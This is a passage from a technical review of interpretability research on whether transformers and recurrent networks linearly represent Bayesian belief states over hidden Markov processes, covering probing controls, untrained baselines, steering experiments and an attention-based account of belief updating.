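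The size of the RRXOR probe is a more serious concern. It reads four layers joined together, so it has at least 256 inputs, while a ten-bit window allows at most 2,046 contexts. It could therefore fit by chance more easily than the Mess3 probe. Shai and colleagues describe the shuffled and held-out regressions for Mess3, where this risk was smaller. However, the error for RRXOR also fell during training as the network's predictions improved, which would not happen if the probe succeeded only because it had many inputs.

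### Why the last layer can lose information about the future

The residual stream after the last layer is used only to produce the scores for the next token. No attention head reads it afterwards, so nothing stored there can reach a later position. Shai makes this point in the interview with Filan. Information that matters only for later tokens has to be present in an earlier layer, where attention can still read it, but the last layer can drop it. For Mess3, the next-token distribution determines the whole belief, so the last layer has to keep all of the belief.

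Filan suggested a simple version of this idea, in which the last layer holds the information relevant to the next token, the layer before it holds the information relevant to the token after that, and so on. Riechers doubted it. Such a network could represent information about only as many future tokens as it has layers, but RRXOR's dependencies have no such limit for an observer who doesn't know where the process is in its cycle.

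The argument explains why the last layer can drop the extra distinctions, but not why a trained network does so. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so leaving the distinctions in place would be simplest. Riechers says in the same interview that the reason is still unclear to him. The argument also does not explain why no single earlier layer contained the complete set of beliefs.

### Linearity as an empirical finding

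When Filan asked why the encoding should be linear, Shai replied, "I don't have a good story". A linear copy of the belief is convenient for later computation because the probability of any future is a linear function of the belief. But the RRXOR transformer mentioned earlier, which Rick Goldstein built by hand for a research hackathon in June 2024, shows that a linear copy isn't necessary.

Gradient descent therefore found a linear solution in cases where a nonlinear one was also possible. This makes the positive results more informative, because a network could have predicted well without representing beliefs linearly, but it also makes negative results harder to interpret, since a linear probe may miss a belief that the network represents nonlinearly.

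### Processes with no finite HMM

Riechers and colleagues extended the method to three processes that no finite HMM can generate, called Bloch Walk, Moon and FRDN, and included Mess3 for comparison. On each process they trained a transformer, a plain recurrent network, an LSTM and a GRU. LSTMs and GRUs are recurrent networks with gates that control how much of the old activation vector is kept at each new token. All sixteen networks had four layers of 64 units each and read eight tokens at a time.

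The regression used all layers together and gave more weight to more probable contexts. Its targets were the state vectors of the smallest generalized HMM, such as the position in the disc for the Bloch Walk, rather than beliefs over hidden states. All four kinds of network reproduced the expected shapes, including the disc and the curved set of states of the Moon process, but networks with random weights did not. On the Bloch Walk, training reduced the error by more than 80% within the first 20 to 40 of 20,000 passes.

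The theory gave more reason to expect this geometry in recurrent networks than in transformers. In a hackathon project that Shai and colleagues cite, Keenan Pepper had already found the Mess3 and RRXOR geometries in recurrent networks. Finding the same geometry in both kinds of network suggests that it comes from the data rather than the architecture.

Riechers and colleagues also tested whether the networks had instead learned an ordinary HMM that approximates the process. They used one in which the next token depends only on the last three. For the Bloch Walk, which has four tokens, this model has 4³ = 64 states, so its beliefs would have fitted into a layer of 64 units. They compared the angles between pairs of state vectors recovered from the transformers and LSTMs with the angles predicted by the three-token model and by the smallest generalized HMM. The generalized HMM gave R² values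 between 0.99 and 1.00 on Mess3, the Bloch Walk and the Moon process. The three-token model gave 0.5 to 0.88 on Mess3, 0.42 to 0.56 on the Bloch Walk and 0.36 on the Moon process.

However, the approximation is a weak baseline. Under it, three tokens fully determine the state, so any two longer contexts count as either identical or completely unrelated. A network would match it only by giving every three-token ending its own direction. The comparison rules out that kind of lookup table, but a larger HMM could come much closer. Because the networks never read more than eight tokens, some enormous finite HMM would reproduce all of their input. The experiment is therefore evidence that the networks found a compact description, but not that they did something no finite HMM could do.

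It also matters whether the next-token distribution already determines the state, as it does for Mess3. The matrices of each process give the answer:

| Process | Tokens | Numbers that specify the state | Does the next-token distribution determine it? | Where a linear probe recovered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | 3 | 2 | yes | last layer |
| RRXOR | 2 | 4 | no | all layers together, no single layer |
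| Bloch Walk | 4 | 2 | yes | all layers together, and increasingly well in later layers |
| Moon | 3 | 2 | yes | all layers together |
| FRDN | 2 | 3 | no | all layers together |

In the Bloch Walk, the probability of "up" minus the probability of "down" is proportional to the vertical position, and the probability of "right" minus the probability of "left" is proportional to the horizontal position. Every next-token probability lies between about 0.18 and 0.32, a range in which the logarithm is almost a straight line. A network that predicts the Bloch Walk well must therefore have something very close to the disc in its last layer, so finding the disc doesn't show that the network keeps information for later use.

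FRDN does test this, though less severely than its definition suggests. One of its tokens resets the state, so the state depends only on how many times the other token has appeared since the last reset, or since the start if there has been none. A window of eight tokens allows at most sixteen different states. Of the five, RRXOR remains the best evidence that networks track more than the next token.

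### What "quantum" means here

Riechers and colleagues describe the networks' representations as "nominally quantum and post-quantum". "Quantum" here refers to the smallest device that could generate the process, not to the hardware or the data. For the Bloch Walk, that device is a single qubit.

"Post-quantum" describes processes, such as Moon, that no finite quantum device can generate. These processes require more general models, which physicists study as hypothetical alternatives to quantum theory. The term is unrelated to post-quantum cryptography.

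Neural networks can represent these states because their activations are nearly continuous. The usual definition of a classical memory allows only a set of separate states with probabilities spread over them. The advantage of qubits in the Bloch Walk is relative to memories defined this way.

The results do not imply that neural networks could replace quantum computers. A generalized HMM needs up to d² numbers to describe a quantum system with d dimensions, and each additional qubit doubles d. Riechers and colleagues use an estimate that breaking RSA encryption would require at least 4,000 error-corrected qubits. A network imitating such a machine would need about 2⁴⁰⁰¹ neurons, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

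### A network trained to generate instead of predict

All of the networks so far learned to predict the next token from earlier ones. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) instead trained plain recurrent networks to generate sequences with the same statistics as those of an HMM with two to five hidden states. The networks' only input was random noise at every step.

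Torre and colleagues found that such a network had only one resting point, rather than a separate one for each hidden state. The activations always returned to it when the noise was switched off. With the noise on, they moved around closed loops, lingering in some regions and crossing quickly between them. Each slow region corresponded to one of the outputs. When Torre and colleagues arranged the hidden states in a chain and added more of them, no further slow regions appeared.

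These networks produced the sequence themselves, so they had nothing to infer, and their lack of a belief geometry does not conflict with the other results. But it means that a network can imitate an HMM's output without containing anything that resembles the HMM's states or an observer's beliefs about them.

### An independent approach from statistics

Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, reached a similar prediction without computational mechanics. Their starting point is the predictive sufficient statistic, a summary of the tokens so far that is as good for predicting the next token as the tokens themselves:

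p(next token | all tokens so far) = p(next token | summary)

For an HMM, the belief state is such a summary, so they expected to find it in a transformer's embeddings, their word for its activation vectors. The definition alone does not guarantee this, because the next-token distribution also satisfies it. The argument that a predictor must also prepare for later tokens singles out the belief state.

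The HMM experiments used generators with four hidden states, 64 tokens and randomly drawn probabilities. Three-layer transformers were trained on sequences of 500 tokens, and a linear probe followed by a softmax was fitted to their activations. The probe used the activations at a given token to recover the belief about which state would emit the next token. Its accuracy averaged 90.8% over ten runs.

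They compared this with related quantities that the network should be less likely to store. One was the output of the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the single most likely sequence of hidden states for a whole text. The probe's accuracy was only 59.8% for the state that Viterbi assigned to the next token, but much of the gap is unavoidable because Viterbi's input included that token and the network's did not. With activations from one token later, the accuracy rose to 80.8%. Accuracy for the belief about the state that had just emitted a token was 86.5% under the same conditions. This is close to 90.8%, as expected, because multiplying this belief by the transition probabilities gives the belief about the next state. The comparison supports the prediction, but less strongly than the lowest figures suggest.

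Zhang and colleagues also tested sources without a changing hidden state. In one, every number in a sequence came from the same bell curve, whose mean and spread the network had to estimate. The activations at the tenth number contained the mean and standard deviation of the first ten. They contained the tenth number exactly but the other nine only roughly, so the network had kept a summary of the sequence at that position rather than a full copy.

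In another test, the data were points drawn from one of 784 possible rectangles. After 50 points, a probe identified the right rectangle 99.5% of the time when all the grid lines were evenly spaced, and 88.5% of the time when they were not. The activation vectors had only 128 entries, too few to represent every possible distribution over 784 rectangles linearly. The probe's softmax makes this less of an obstacle, because a few large scores are enough to describe a belief that has narrowed to a few rectangles.

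A longer version of the study, also titled *What Should Embeddings Embed?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), adds experiments in which large language models encode the mixture of topics in a document. Activations tend to match beliefs less closely in such experiments than in those with small HMMs. When Jerpelea fitted a regression to beliefs about a hidden variable planted in natural-looking text, the best layer reached an R² of 0.49.

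## Whether the belief is learned and whether the model uses it

A successful probe shows that a belief can be decoded from a network's activations. It does not show that training put the belief there, or that the network's output depends on it. Each of the three claims needs its own test:

| Claim | Test | What the result has to beat |
|---|---|---|
| The belief can be decoded | Fit a probe and check it on new contexts | The same probe fitted to shuffled beliefs |
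| Training put it there | Fit the same probe to other inputs | An untrained copy of the network, and the recent tokens themselves |
| The output depends on it | Change the activations and compare the output with the theory | Changes of the same size in random directions or towards a wrong belief |

### How an untrained network can pass

An untrained transformer has random weights, but its activations still contain information about the input. Each token has its own random embedding, which the residual stream carries to the last layer. The attention weights are close to uniform, so the heads add a rough average of the earlier tokens. A linear probe can recover the latest token and a rough record of the earlier ones, because it has 64 numbers to work with and only a few possible tokens to tell apart.

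That may be enough, because a belief can be nearly a linear function of the recent tokens. Suppose that each token is only weak evidence about the state that emitted it. Let π be the stationary distribution, T the matrix of transition probabilities summed over tokens, and e(x) the shift that token x would cause in a belief equal to π. If the shifts are small enough for their products to be negligible, repeated Bayesian updating gives

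belief ≈ π + e(latest token)T + e(token before it)T² + e(token before that)T³ + …

Each token contributes a fixed vector, and older contributions shrink with each application of T. A probe that can read the last few tokens can add up these terms itself, so it can succeed even if the network does no Bayesian calculation.

The shuffled regression in the Mess3 experiment cannot detect this problem. Shuffled beliefs are unrelated to the tokens, so a probe fails on them whether or not the network is trained. Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, have the same limitation. In a control task, researchers give every word a fixed random label, such as 3 for each occurrence of "cat", and compare the probe's accuracy on these labels with its accuracy on the real ones. If the probe does equally well on both, it is flexible enough to have learned the real labels by itself.

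Both controls test the probe. Researchers can assess the effect of training by fitting the same probe to an untrained network or to a list of the recent tokens. For natural-looking text, Jerpelea adds a stricter baseline, a second model trained on text from the same source but without the planted hidden variable. This model has learned everything else about the text, so general knowledge of language cannot explain a difference between the two models.

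### Belief probes in Markovian Circuit Tracing

*Markovian Circuit Tracing*, by Abdullah X, is the most direct challenge to the claim that training creates the belief. He trained two-layer transformers with a 64-dimensional residual stream on HMMs with four hidden states and six tokens. He kept the transition probabilities the same but varied how much a token reveals about the state. For example, the first state emits its most common token 78% of the time in the easy version, 45% in the medium version and 24% in the hard one. He trained five networks with different random seeds on each version.

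A linear probe then estimated the exact belief from the activations. The table gives its R² and its KL divergence from the exact belief, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero when they are identical:

| Version | R², trained network | KL, trained network | KL, untrained network | KL, last four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.925 | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Medium | 0.849 | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
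| Hard | 0.777 | 0.00294 | 0.00293 | 0.000401 |

The high R² values would look like a success on their own. But the untrained networks did about as well as the trained ones, and a probe that saw only the last four tokens did better than either. (All the divergences are small in the hard version because the belief never moves far from its average.)

The transition matrix helps explain why four tokens are enough. Its second-largest eigenvalue is about 0.65, so even the slowest-fading part of an old belief shrinks by about a third at each step, and only about a sixth of it remains after four steps.

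The trained networks had also learned very little. Training stopped once the loss came within 0.02 nats per token of the optimum (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With 1,200 training sequences, batches of 256 and at most 30 passes through the data, each network received no more than about 150 weight updates. In the hard version, the emission probabilities imply that a predictor that could see the hidden state would have a loss only about 0.019 nats per token lower than one that knew only how common each token is. A network that ignored the context could therefore have met the stopping rule. The networks' average excess loss was 0.0190 nats, so the hard version provides almost no evidence about what a well-trained transformer represents.

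### Transitions, swaps and forcing

Abdullah X also tested whether the activations form regions that behave like the four hidden states. He sorted them into four clusters of nearby vectors and used labeled sequences to match each cluster to a state. On new sequences, he counted how often the activations moved from one cluster to another and compared these frequencies with the true transition probabilities. The table gives the KL divergence, so lower is better:

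| Version | Trained | Untrained | Last four tokens | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 1.032 | 0.359 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.964 | 0.359 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.779 | 0.359 |

In the easy version, the untrained networks again did nearly as well as the trained ones. In the medium version, the trained networks did better for every seed, by 0.049 on average, which is the study's best evidence that training changed anything. In the hard version, the trained networks did no better than random labels, and the untrained ones only slightly better.

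The last four tokens gave the best estimate of the belief but by far the worst estimate of the transitions. One likely reason is that successive four-token windows share three tokens, so the clusters follow one another in patterns that come from the sliding window. Transition recovery therefore measures both how much information there is and how it is arranged.

To test whether the model uses the belief, Abdullah X replaced the activations for one sequence with those for another and measured how much the predicted distribution changed. In the easy version, the average KL divergence was 0.009 when both sets of activations came from the same cluster and 0.236 when they came from different clusters. The figures were 0.007 and 0.080 in the medium version, and 0.001 and 0.003 in the hard version.

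This is weaker evidence of use than it looks, because the swap probably happens after the model's last layer. The location is labeled "resid_post_1" in the study, and layers are usually numbered from zero, which would make this the residual stream after the second of two layers. Only the conversion to token probabilities comes after that, so swapping the activations amounts to swapping the predictions. The result shows that contexts in the same cluster lead to similar predictions, but not that any later computation reads a belief.

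In another test, state forcing, he replaced the activation with the average of a cluster and compared the output with what the matching state would emit. In the easy version, the divergence from this target was 0.785 with the original activation, 0.323 with the right cluster and 0.938 with a wrong one. In the medium version, it was 0.385, 0.188 and 0.394. In the hard version, the right and wrong clusters had almost the same effect (0.0223 and 0.0228).

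The target is complete certainty about the state, which no context can provide. No transition in the matrix has a probability above 0.7, so before a token appears, an ideal observer can never be more than 70% sure which state will emit it. The limit for the fourth state is 25%. The remaining error of 0.323 therefore doesn't show that the network represents the belief badly. A fairer target would be a belief that some context can produce.

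### Why other untrained networks failed

Riechers and colleagues, by contrast, found a much higher probe error in untrained networks than in trained ones. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | *Markovian Circuit Tracing* | Riechers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Processes | Four-state HMMs | Mess3, Bloch Walk, Moon, FRDN |
| Sequence length | 40 tokens | 8 tokens |
| Activations probed | One layer, 64 numbers | All four layers, 256 numbers |
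| Measure of error | KL divergence | Root mean squared error |
| Updates to each transformer | At most about 150 | 400,000 to 4 million |
| Seeds | 5 | 1 |

Sequence length and the choice of layers cannot explain the conflict. A random network should preserve a sequence of eight tokens better than a sequence of 40, and a probe with 256 inputs should recover more information from it than a probe with 64. Both differences should have improved the probe results on the untrained networks of Riechers and colleagues.

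The choice of process probably matters. In the Bloch Walk, each "up" or "down" token reverses the sign of the horizontal position and shrinks it slightly. After a "right" token the position is 0.27. An "up" changes it to −0.26, and another "up" changes it to 0.24. The effect of the "right" token on the belief therefore depends on whether an odd or even number of "up" and "down" tokens follow it, and no fixed weight for "a 'right' token three steps ago" can express this. A record of the recent tokens is much less useful here than in the HMMs of *Markovian Circuit Tracing*. But the untrained networks also did badly on Mess3, whose belief has no reversals.

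The choice of error measure can exaggerate the difference between a trained and an untrained network. For example, if a probe reaches an R² of 0.85 on the untrained network and 0.999 on the trained one, its root mean squared error is about 12 times as high on the untrained network, even though most of the belief can be decoded from that network.

The largest difference is in the amount of training. Riechers and colleagues' networks needed 4,000 to 8,000 updates to make most of their progress on the Bloch Walk. Abdullah X's networks stopped learning long before that, although their learning rate was three times as high. His trained networks may have resembled untrained ones because training had changed them so little.

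A later study supports this explanation. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, trained four-layer transformers for 40,000 steps on several HMMs, including Mess3, until the loss was within 0.0005 nats of the optimum. A probe recovered the belief better from these networks than from an untrained network or from the last eight tokens, even for parts of the belief that don't affect the next token. Training therefore seems to add a belief representation, but a probe's R² alone cannot show this, and some processes are too simple to reveal a difference between the trained networks and these baselines.

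### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction defines what it means for a network to carry out a calculation, and any claim that a model uses a belief depends on such a definition. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm as a graph of variables, each calculated from earlier ones. In Bayesian updating, the old belief and the new token determine the new belief, which determines the prediction. A network implements the algorithm if its activations can be mapped to the variables so that changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

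The usual test is an interchange intervention, which copies activations from one run into another, as in the Rome and Paris example, but only the part that supposedly holds the belief. If the hypothesis is right, the network should then make the prediction that matches the copied belief. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), which studies how models track what characters in a story believe, measures success by interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of cases in which the network and the hypothesized algorithm agree after the same change is made to both.

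Even perfect accuracy can be meaningless if the mapping is flexible enough. Sutter and colleagues prove that, for any network and any algorithm, some mapping aligns the two under fairly weak assumptions, mainly that different inputs produce different activations and that some activations lead to each possible output. A complicated mapping can recover the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would do, and set new activations that produce the required output. In their experiments, such mappings reached 100% accuracy in language models with random weights, on a task those models could not do. The problem does not arise for linear mappings. Interventions therefore need an untrained baseline and a simple mapping just as much as probes do.

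### What a good intervention on a belief looks like

The theory predicts the effect of changing a belief in more detail than is possible for most features. If an intervention moves the activations from belief b to belief b′, the probability of every token x should become b′T(x)1. An increase in one token's probability is not enough evidence, since many unrelated changes could cause it. The new belief b′ should also be a valid probability distribution, because the theory makes no prediction when the entries are negative or don't sum to 1. Ideally, some real context produces b′.

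In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) ran such a test on the Mess3 transformer that Shai and colleagues had trained. They started from three beliefs, one near each corner of the triangle, and steered the activations towards 496 evenly spaced target beliefs. They moved the belief by making the smallest change in the activations that would change the probe's output by the desired amount. They then compared all three next-token probabilities with the correct ones.

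They tried this with an ordinary least-squares probe and with ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights. For comparison, they used distributed alignment search, which ignores decoding and looks directly for directions whose interchange has the right effect on the output:

| Method | Error in decoding the belief | Error in the steered predictions | Variance of activations along the directions |
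|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 |

The least-squares probe decoded the belief best, but steering with it had almost no effect on the model's output. The ridge probe decoded the belief about 40 times worse, but steering with it moved the model's predictions close to the correct ones.

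### Why the most accurate probe failed to steer

Emneby and colleagues explain the failure by splitting the activations into uncorrelated directions. If the activations have variance σ² along one of them and covariance c with the belief, the probe's weight on that direction is

w = c / (σ² + λ/n)

where n is the number of contexts and λ is the strength of the ridge penalty. In ordinary least squares λ is zero, so a direction along which the activations hardly vary can get a huge weight from a tiny covariance.

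A probe might have two inputs, a signal that the network uses and noise that it doesn't. The signal has a typical size of 1 and a weight of 1 in the probe, while the noise has a typical size of a millionth and a weight of 1,000. The noise changes the probe's output by only about 0.001, so decoding remains accurate. But the smallest change to the inputs that raises the output by 0.5 shifts the noise by about 0.0005 and the signal by less than a millionth, so the network's predictions stay the same.

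In the Mess3 network, 91.5% of the probe's squared weight was on a single direction whose variance was about 10⁻¹⁸. Emneby and colleagues do not establish why this direction covaried with the belief. Rounding error is one possible cause, because they recorded the activations after a normalization step that should remove all variance along one direction.

Testing on new contexts did not reveal the least-squares probe's fault, because it still decoded the belief about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the ridge penalty by its effect on interventions. This means the causal data help select the ridge probe, but only from about a dozen directions that regression had already found.

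The penalty can make a probe miss information that is present. Li and colleagues shrank part of a perfectly encoded belief to 3% of its size and adjusted the readout to compensate, so no information was lost. For that part of the belief, the R² of an ordinary least-squares probe stayed at 0.954, while a ridge probe's fell to 0.139. An unpenalized probe is better for detecting information, although a penalized one is better for finding a direction to steer along.

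The successful interventions show that moving the belief along the right directions changes the Mess3 predictions to match. But Emneby and colleagues intervened just before the final conversion to token probabilities, and for Mess3 those probabilities completely determine the belief. Any network that predicted the process well would have to pass such a test. Passing doesn't show that the network uses its current belief to calculate later ones.

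Li and colleagues tested whether models use the belief by swapping part of it at one position and measuring how the predictions for later tokens changed. In a GRU, which has to carry everything forward in one vector, the swap had 99% to 104% of the effect it would have on an exact Bayesian observer, however many tokens later they measured it. In transformers, the effect two tokens later was 37% to 77% of the Bayesian one, even when they changed every layer at every position up to that point. The original tokens stay in place during the swap, so a transformer can recalculate some of the old belief from them. A weak effect therefore does not prove that a transformer ignores the belief.

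### Readable directions that do not steer language models

The same gap appears in pretrained models, whose variables are rarely as well defined as a belief about Mess3. Emneby and colleagues repeated their comparison on Llama-2-7B, using the birth years of 8,000 people. They copied the value along a probe's direction from one person's activations to another's and checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to match. With the least-squares probe, the squared error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The ridge probe reduced it to 7.1 and distributed alignment search to 6.4. The model used birth-year information, but the least-squares probe had found the wrong direction.

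Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, studied the gap between what a probe can read from a model and what the model uses. The study covered six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, whose training checkpoints are public. At each of eight checkpoints, Xun trained a probe to read a variable related to the correct answer from the activations, then steered the model by adding the probe's direction to the activations and measured the effect on the answer. In every model, the probe could separate the variable's two values almost perfectly from the first checkpoint, at step 1,000. Steering had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, it pushed the output away from the correct answer.

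Xun concludes that representations become readable long before they can influence behavior. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion requires, because the study has no untrained checkpoint. At step 1,000, the probe was already nearly perfect although the 12-billion-parameter model's answers were close to chance, so the probe may have been detecting the wording of the prompt. By contrast, in another Pythia study, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a probe for an association set up in the prompt became more accurate during training in the 1-, 1.4- and 6.9-billion-parameter models and ended above chance, but showed no clear improvement in the two smallest models.

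The failure to steer is also hard to interpret. Xun tested only the direction that the probe had found, which could be as misleading as the least-squares direction in Llama. For the two largest models, measurement noise exceeded the largest effect found in any model. The study shows that an accurate probe doesn't guarantee a useful direction for steering, but it doesn't rule out that the models used the variable.

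Other studies also find that how well information can be decoded from a model does not reliably indicate how much it influences the model's output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that the category a word belongs to can be decoded in four models, but that in one of them, Qwen3 14B, the decoded directions often have little control over predictions. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), the accuracy of a model's decoded beliefs did not predict how close its choices came to the ideal ones. The paper warns against concluding that the beliefs were irrelevant. A model with a correct belief will also seem undecided if all the options are about equally good.

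### A belief that stays in place but loses its influence

In most of these cases, the model may use the variable along some direction that the probe missed. Li and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by measuring use without a probe. The hidden state in their main experiment has two independent parts, and each token gives evidence about both. After training a transformer to predict the tokens, they fine-tuned it to answer a query about the first part only. They compared pairs of sequences that gave the same evidence about the first part but different evidence about the second. If the answers to a pair differed, the network must have used its belief about the second part.

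After fine-tuning on examples of correct answers, the change was only 15% as large as before. A probe still recovered the component of this belief that affects the next token, with 98% of its original R². The information was still there, but the answers had largely stopped depending on it. When Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a strong penalty for departing from the original model's predictions, the network answered equally well and its answers remained fully sensitive to the second part.

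The network's use of the belief also depended on the type of output. When the fine-tuned network predicted ordinary tokens instead of answering a query, its predictions still responded to the second part of the state 56% as strongly as before.

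## How attention computes a belief

The transformer's design makes computing a belief awkward. Under Bayes' rule, each belief depends on the one before it, so an observer who has read 100 tokens has made 100 updates in a row. A recurrent network can work in the same way, but an attention layer processes all positions at once and combines only vectors computed before the layer began. A position therefore never receives the belief that the same layer is computing for the previous position.

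### One correction for each token

Piotrowski and colleagues, in *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, proposed a form of updating that fits into a single weighted sum. It starts from the stationary distribution π and adds one correction for each token in the context:

belief ≈ π + e(latest token) + e(token before it)T + e(token before that)T² + …

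Here e(z) is the probability of each hidden state given only that the latest token was z, minus π. The matrix of transition probabilities, T, carries old evidence forward by one step. Essentially the same approximation lets a linear probe succeed on some untrained networks, but here the trained network calculates it.

For Mess3, let α = 0.6 be the probability that a state emits its matching token and x = 0.15 the probability of moving to each of the other two states. After a single A, the exact belief is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), so e(A) is about (0.267, −0.133, −0.133). (The paper's main text writes e(z) with a matrix normalized row by row, which would give 0.52 instead of 0.6. For Mess3, the two versions of e(z) point in the same direction and differ only in length.) Here, each step of T shrinks a correction to 0.55 of its size. After AA, the sum gives state A a probability of 0.333 + 0.267 + 0.55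 × 0.267, or 0.747.

| Context | Exact belief (A, B, C) | Additive belief (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.600, 0.200, 0.200) | (0.600, 0.200, 0.200) |
| AA | (0.735, 0.133, 0.133) | (0.747, 0.127, 0.127) |
| AB | (0.316, 0.513, 0.171) | (0.347, 0.527, 0.127) |
| AAA | (0.788, 0.106, 0.106) | (0.827, 0.086, 0.086) |
| an endless run of A | (0.818, 0.091, 0.091) | (0.926, 0.037, 0.037) |

The additive belief is close to the Bayesian belief for short contexts but drifts away from it in long runs. Each new A adds the same 0.267 to the belief in state A, whereas under Bayes' rule a token changes the belief less when the observer already expected it.

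In a long run of A, the corrections form a geometric series, and the sum approaches

⅓ + (α − ⅓)/(3x)

This is greater than 1 whenever α is greater than ⅓ + 2x, so the sum falls outside the triangle and is no longer a probability distribution. With x = 0.15, the limit for α is about 0.63. The Mess3 process from the earlier experiments, with x = 0.05 and α = 0.85, is far above its limit of 0.43. For this process, the sum already gives state A a "probability" of 1.29 after AA, while the exact value is 0.975. Activations can hold such a vector, but some later step has to turn it into a usable belief.

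### From eigenvalues to attention weights

The factor 0.55 comes from the transition matrix. For any belief b in Mess3,

bT = (1 − 3x)b + x(1, 1, 1)

so one step without new evidence keeps the direction in which b differs from π and multiplies the difference by 1 − 3x. In the language of linear algebra, 1 − 3x is an eigenvalue of T. The other eigenvalue is 1, and it belongs to the stationary distribution, which doesn't change. After n steps, a correction has shrunk to (1 − 3x)ⁿ of its original size.

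For other HMMs, you can usually split a correction into components, one for each eigenvalue of T, that each shrink at their own rate. The distance between two tokens then affects the correction only through powers of the eigenvalues. This suits attention, in which a single number determines how strongly one position affects another.

The rest of the derivation concerns a single attention head. Let A(d,s) be the weight that position d gives to an earlier position s, and let v(s) be the vector that the head copies from s, seen in the plane of the belief triangle. If the head computes the additive belief, then

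A(d,s) v(s) = (1 − 3x)^(d−s) e(token at s)

The vector v(s) is the same for every destination d, so only the weight can shrink with distance. The equation has several consequences that researchers can check in a trained network:

- The weight on a given token should fall by a factor of 1 − 3x with each further position, whatever the tokens are.
- All the vectors copied from the same token should be parallel and point towards that token's corner of the triangle.
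- The length of v(s) should be inversely proportional to the weight that the next position gives to s.

Attention weights must sum to 1, but the weights in the additive belief sum to more. With x = 0.15, the belief's weights are 1, 0.55, 0.30 and so on, and their total approaches 2.2. The network can compensate by using longer vectors, and the current token's embedding supplies part of that token's correction.

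The first token also needs special treatment. If every position after the first puts the same weight on itself, each has the same total weight left for earlier tokens. Position 2 puts all of this remainder on the first token, while later positions put only 45% of it on the immediately preceding token and the rest on older ones. The weight from position 2 to position 1 must then be about 2.2 times the weight between any later pair of neighbors, and v(1) must be shorter by the same factor.

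### What the trained networks contain

Piotrowski and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with a 64-dimensional residual stream, a separate one for each setting of x and α. To see the arrangement of the activations, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. Unlike a regression, it uses no beliefs as targets, so it cannot pull the points towards an expected shape. (In some cases they rotated the result slightly to line it up with the theory.)

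In a network trained with x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the copied vectors formed three clusters, one per token, at the corners of a triangle. The attention weights were almost the same for every token sequence and fell with distance at close to the predicted rate. The weight from position 2 to position 1 was much larger than the weights between later adjacent positions, and the first vector was correspondingly shorter.

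The activations also formed one fractal after attention but before the MLP, which matched the additive beliefs, and a different one after the MLP, which matched the exact beliefs. The additive account therefore explains the first fractal, while the theory of optimal prediction alone does not.

The embeddings were parallel to the copied vectors, as predicted, but at the first two positions they pointed opposite to the predicted direction. Piotrowski and colleagues have no explanation for this.

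The match was closest for α between 0.2 and 0.6 and became gradually worse outside that range. The networks may depart from the additive rule there because the rule stops producing valid probabilities. With x = 0.15, the additive belief stays inside the triangle for every context only if α is between about 0.18 and 0.63. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but the two ranges are similar.

### What is left for the MLP

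The MLP works on each position separately, so it has to turn the additive belief into the exact one without using the earlier tokens again. Piotrowski and colleagues say it continuously warps the fractal, stretching some regions and compressing others. They do not give a formula for this warping, which is the largest gap in their account.

The warping cannot be a simple one. With the same settings as before, AAAB and BBBA have almost identical additive beliefs:

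| Context | Additive belief (A, B, C) | Exact belief (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| AAAB | (0.472, 0.464, 0.064) | (0.412, 0.441, 0.147) |
| BBBA | (0.464, 0.472, 0.064) | (0.441, 0.412, 0.147) |

After AAAB, the additive belief slightly favors A, but the correct belief favors B. Stretching and compressing the triangle alone would not reverse the order of two such points. The MLP probably also needs other information, such as the identity of the latest token, which the residual stream may contain. Two directions account for 89% of the variance after attention in this network, and a third, which the paper does not identify, brings the total to 99%.

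An MLP of limited size can only approximate the required function, which is consistent with the imperfect convergence that Farrugia-Roberts observed in longer training.

### Why some processes need two heads

If x is greater than ⅓, the eigenvalue 1 − 3x is negative. With x = 0.5, for example, the process always leaves its current state, so an A one step ago is evidence against state A now, and an A two steps ago is weak evidence for it. The weights in the additive belief are then 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 and so on.

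One attention head cannot produce this pattern. Its weights are never negative, and the vector it copies from a position is the same for every later position, so the same token cannot push the belief one way at odd distances and the other way at even distances. Two heads can produce it together if one attends to tokens at even distances and copies vectors that point towards each token's corner, while the other attends to tokens at odd distances and copies vectors that point away from it.

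The experimental results matched this prediction. When x was 0.5, a one-layer network with a single head learned an incomplete version of the belief geometry and predicted less well. With two heads, the geometry was close to correct, the copied vectors pointed in opposite directions, and the combined attention patterns alternated as predicted. The second head's extra parameters could improve predictions on their own, but they would not explain why the heads divided the distances this way.

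### Where the additive account fails

All of this evidence comes from one-layer networks trained on Mess3, a process in which every token can follow every context and all corrections fade at the same rate. It was obtained by comparing the theory with the networks' weights and activations, without intervening on the activations.

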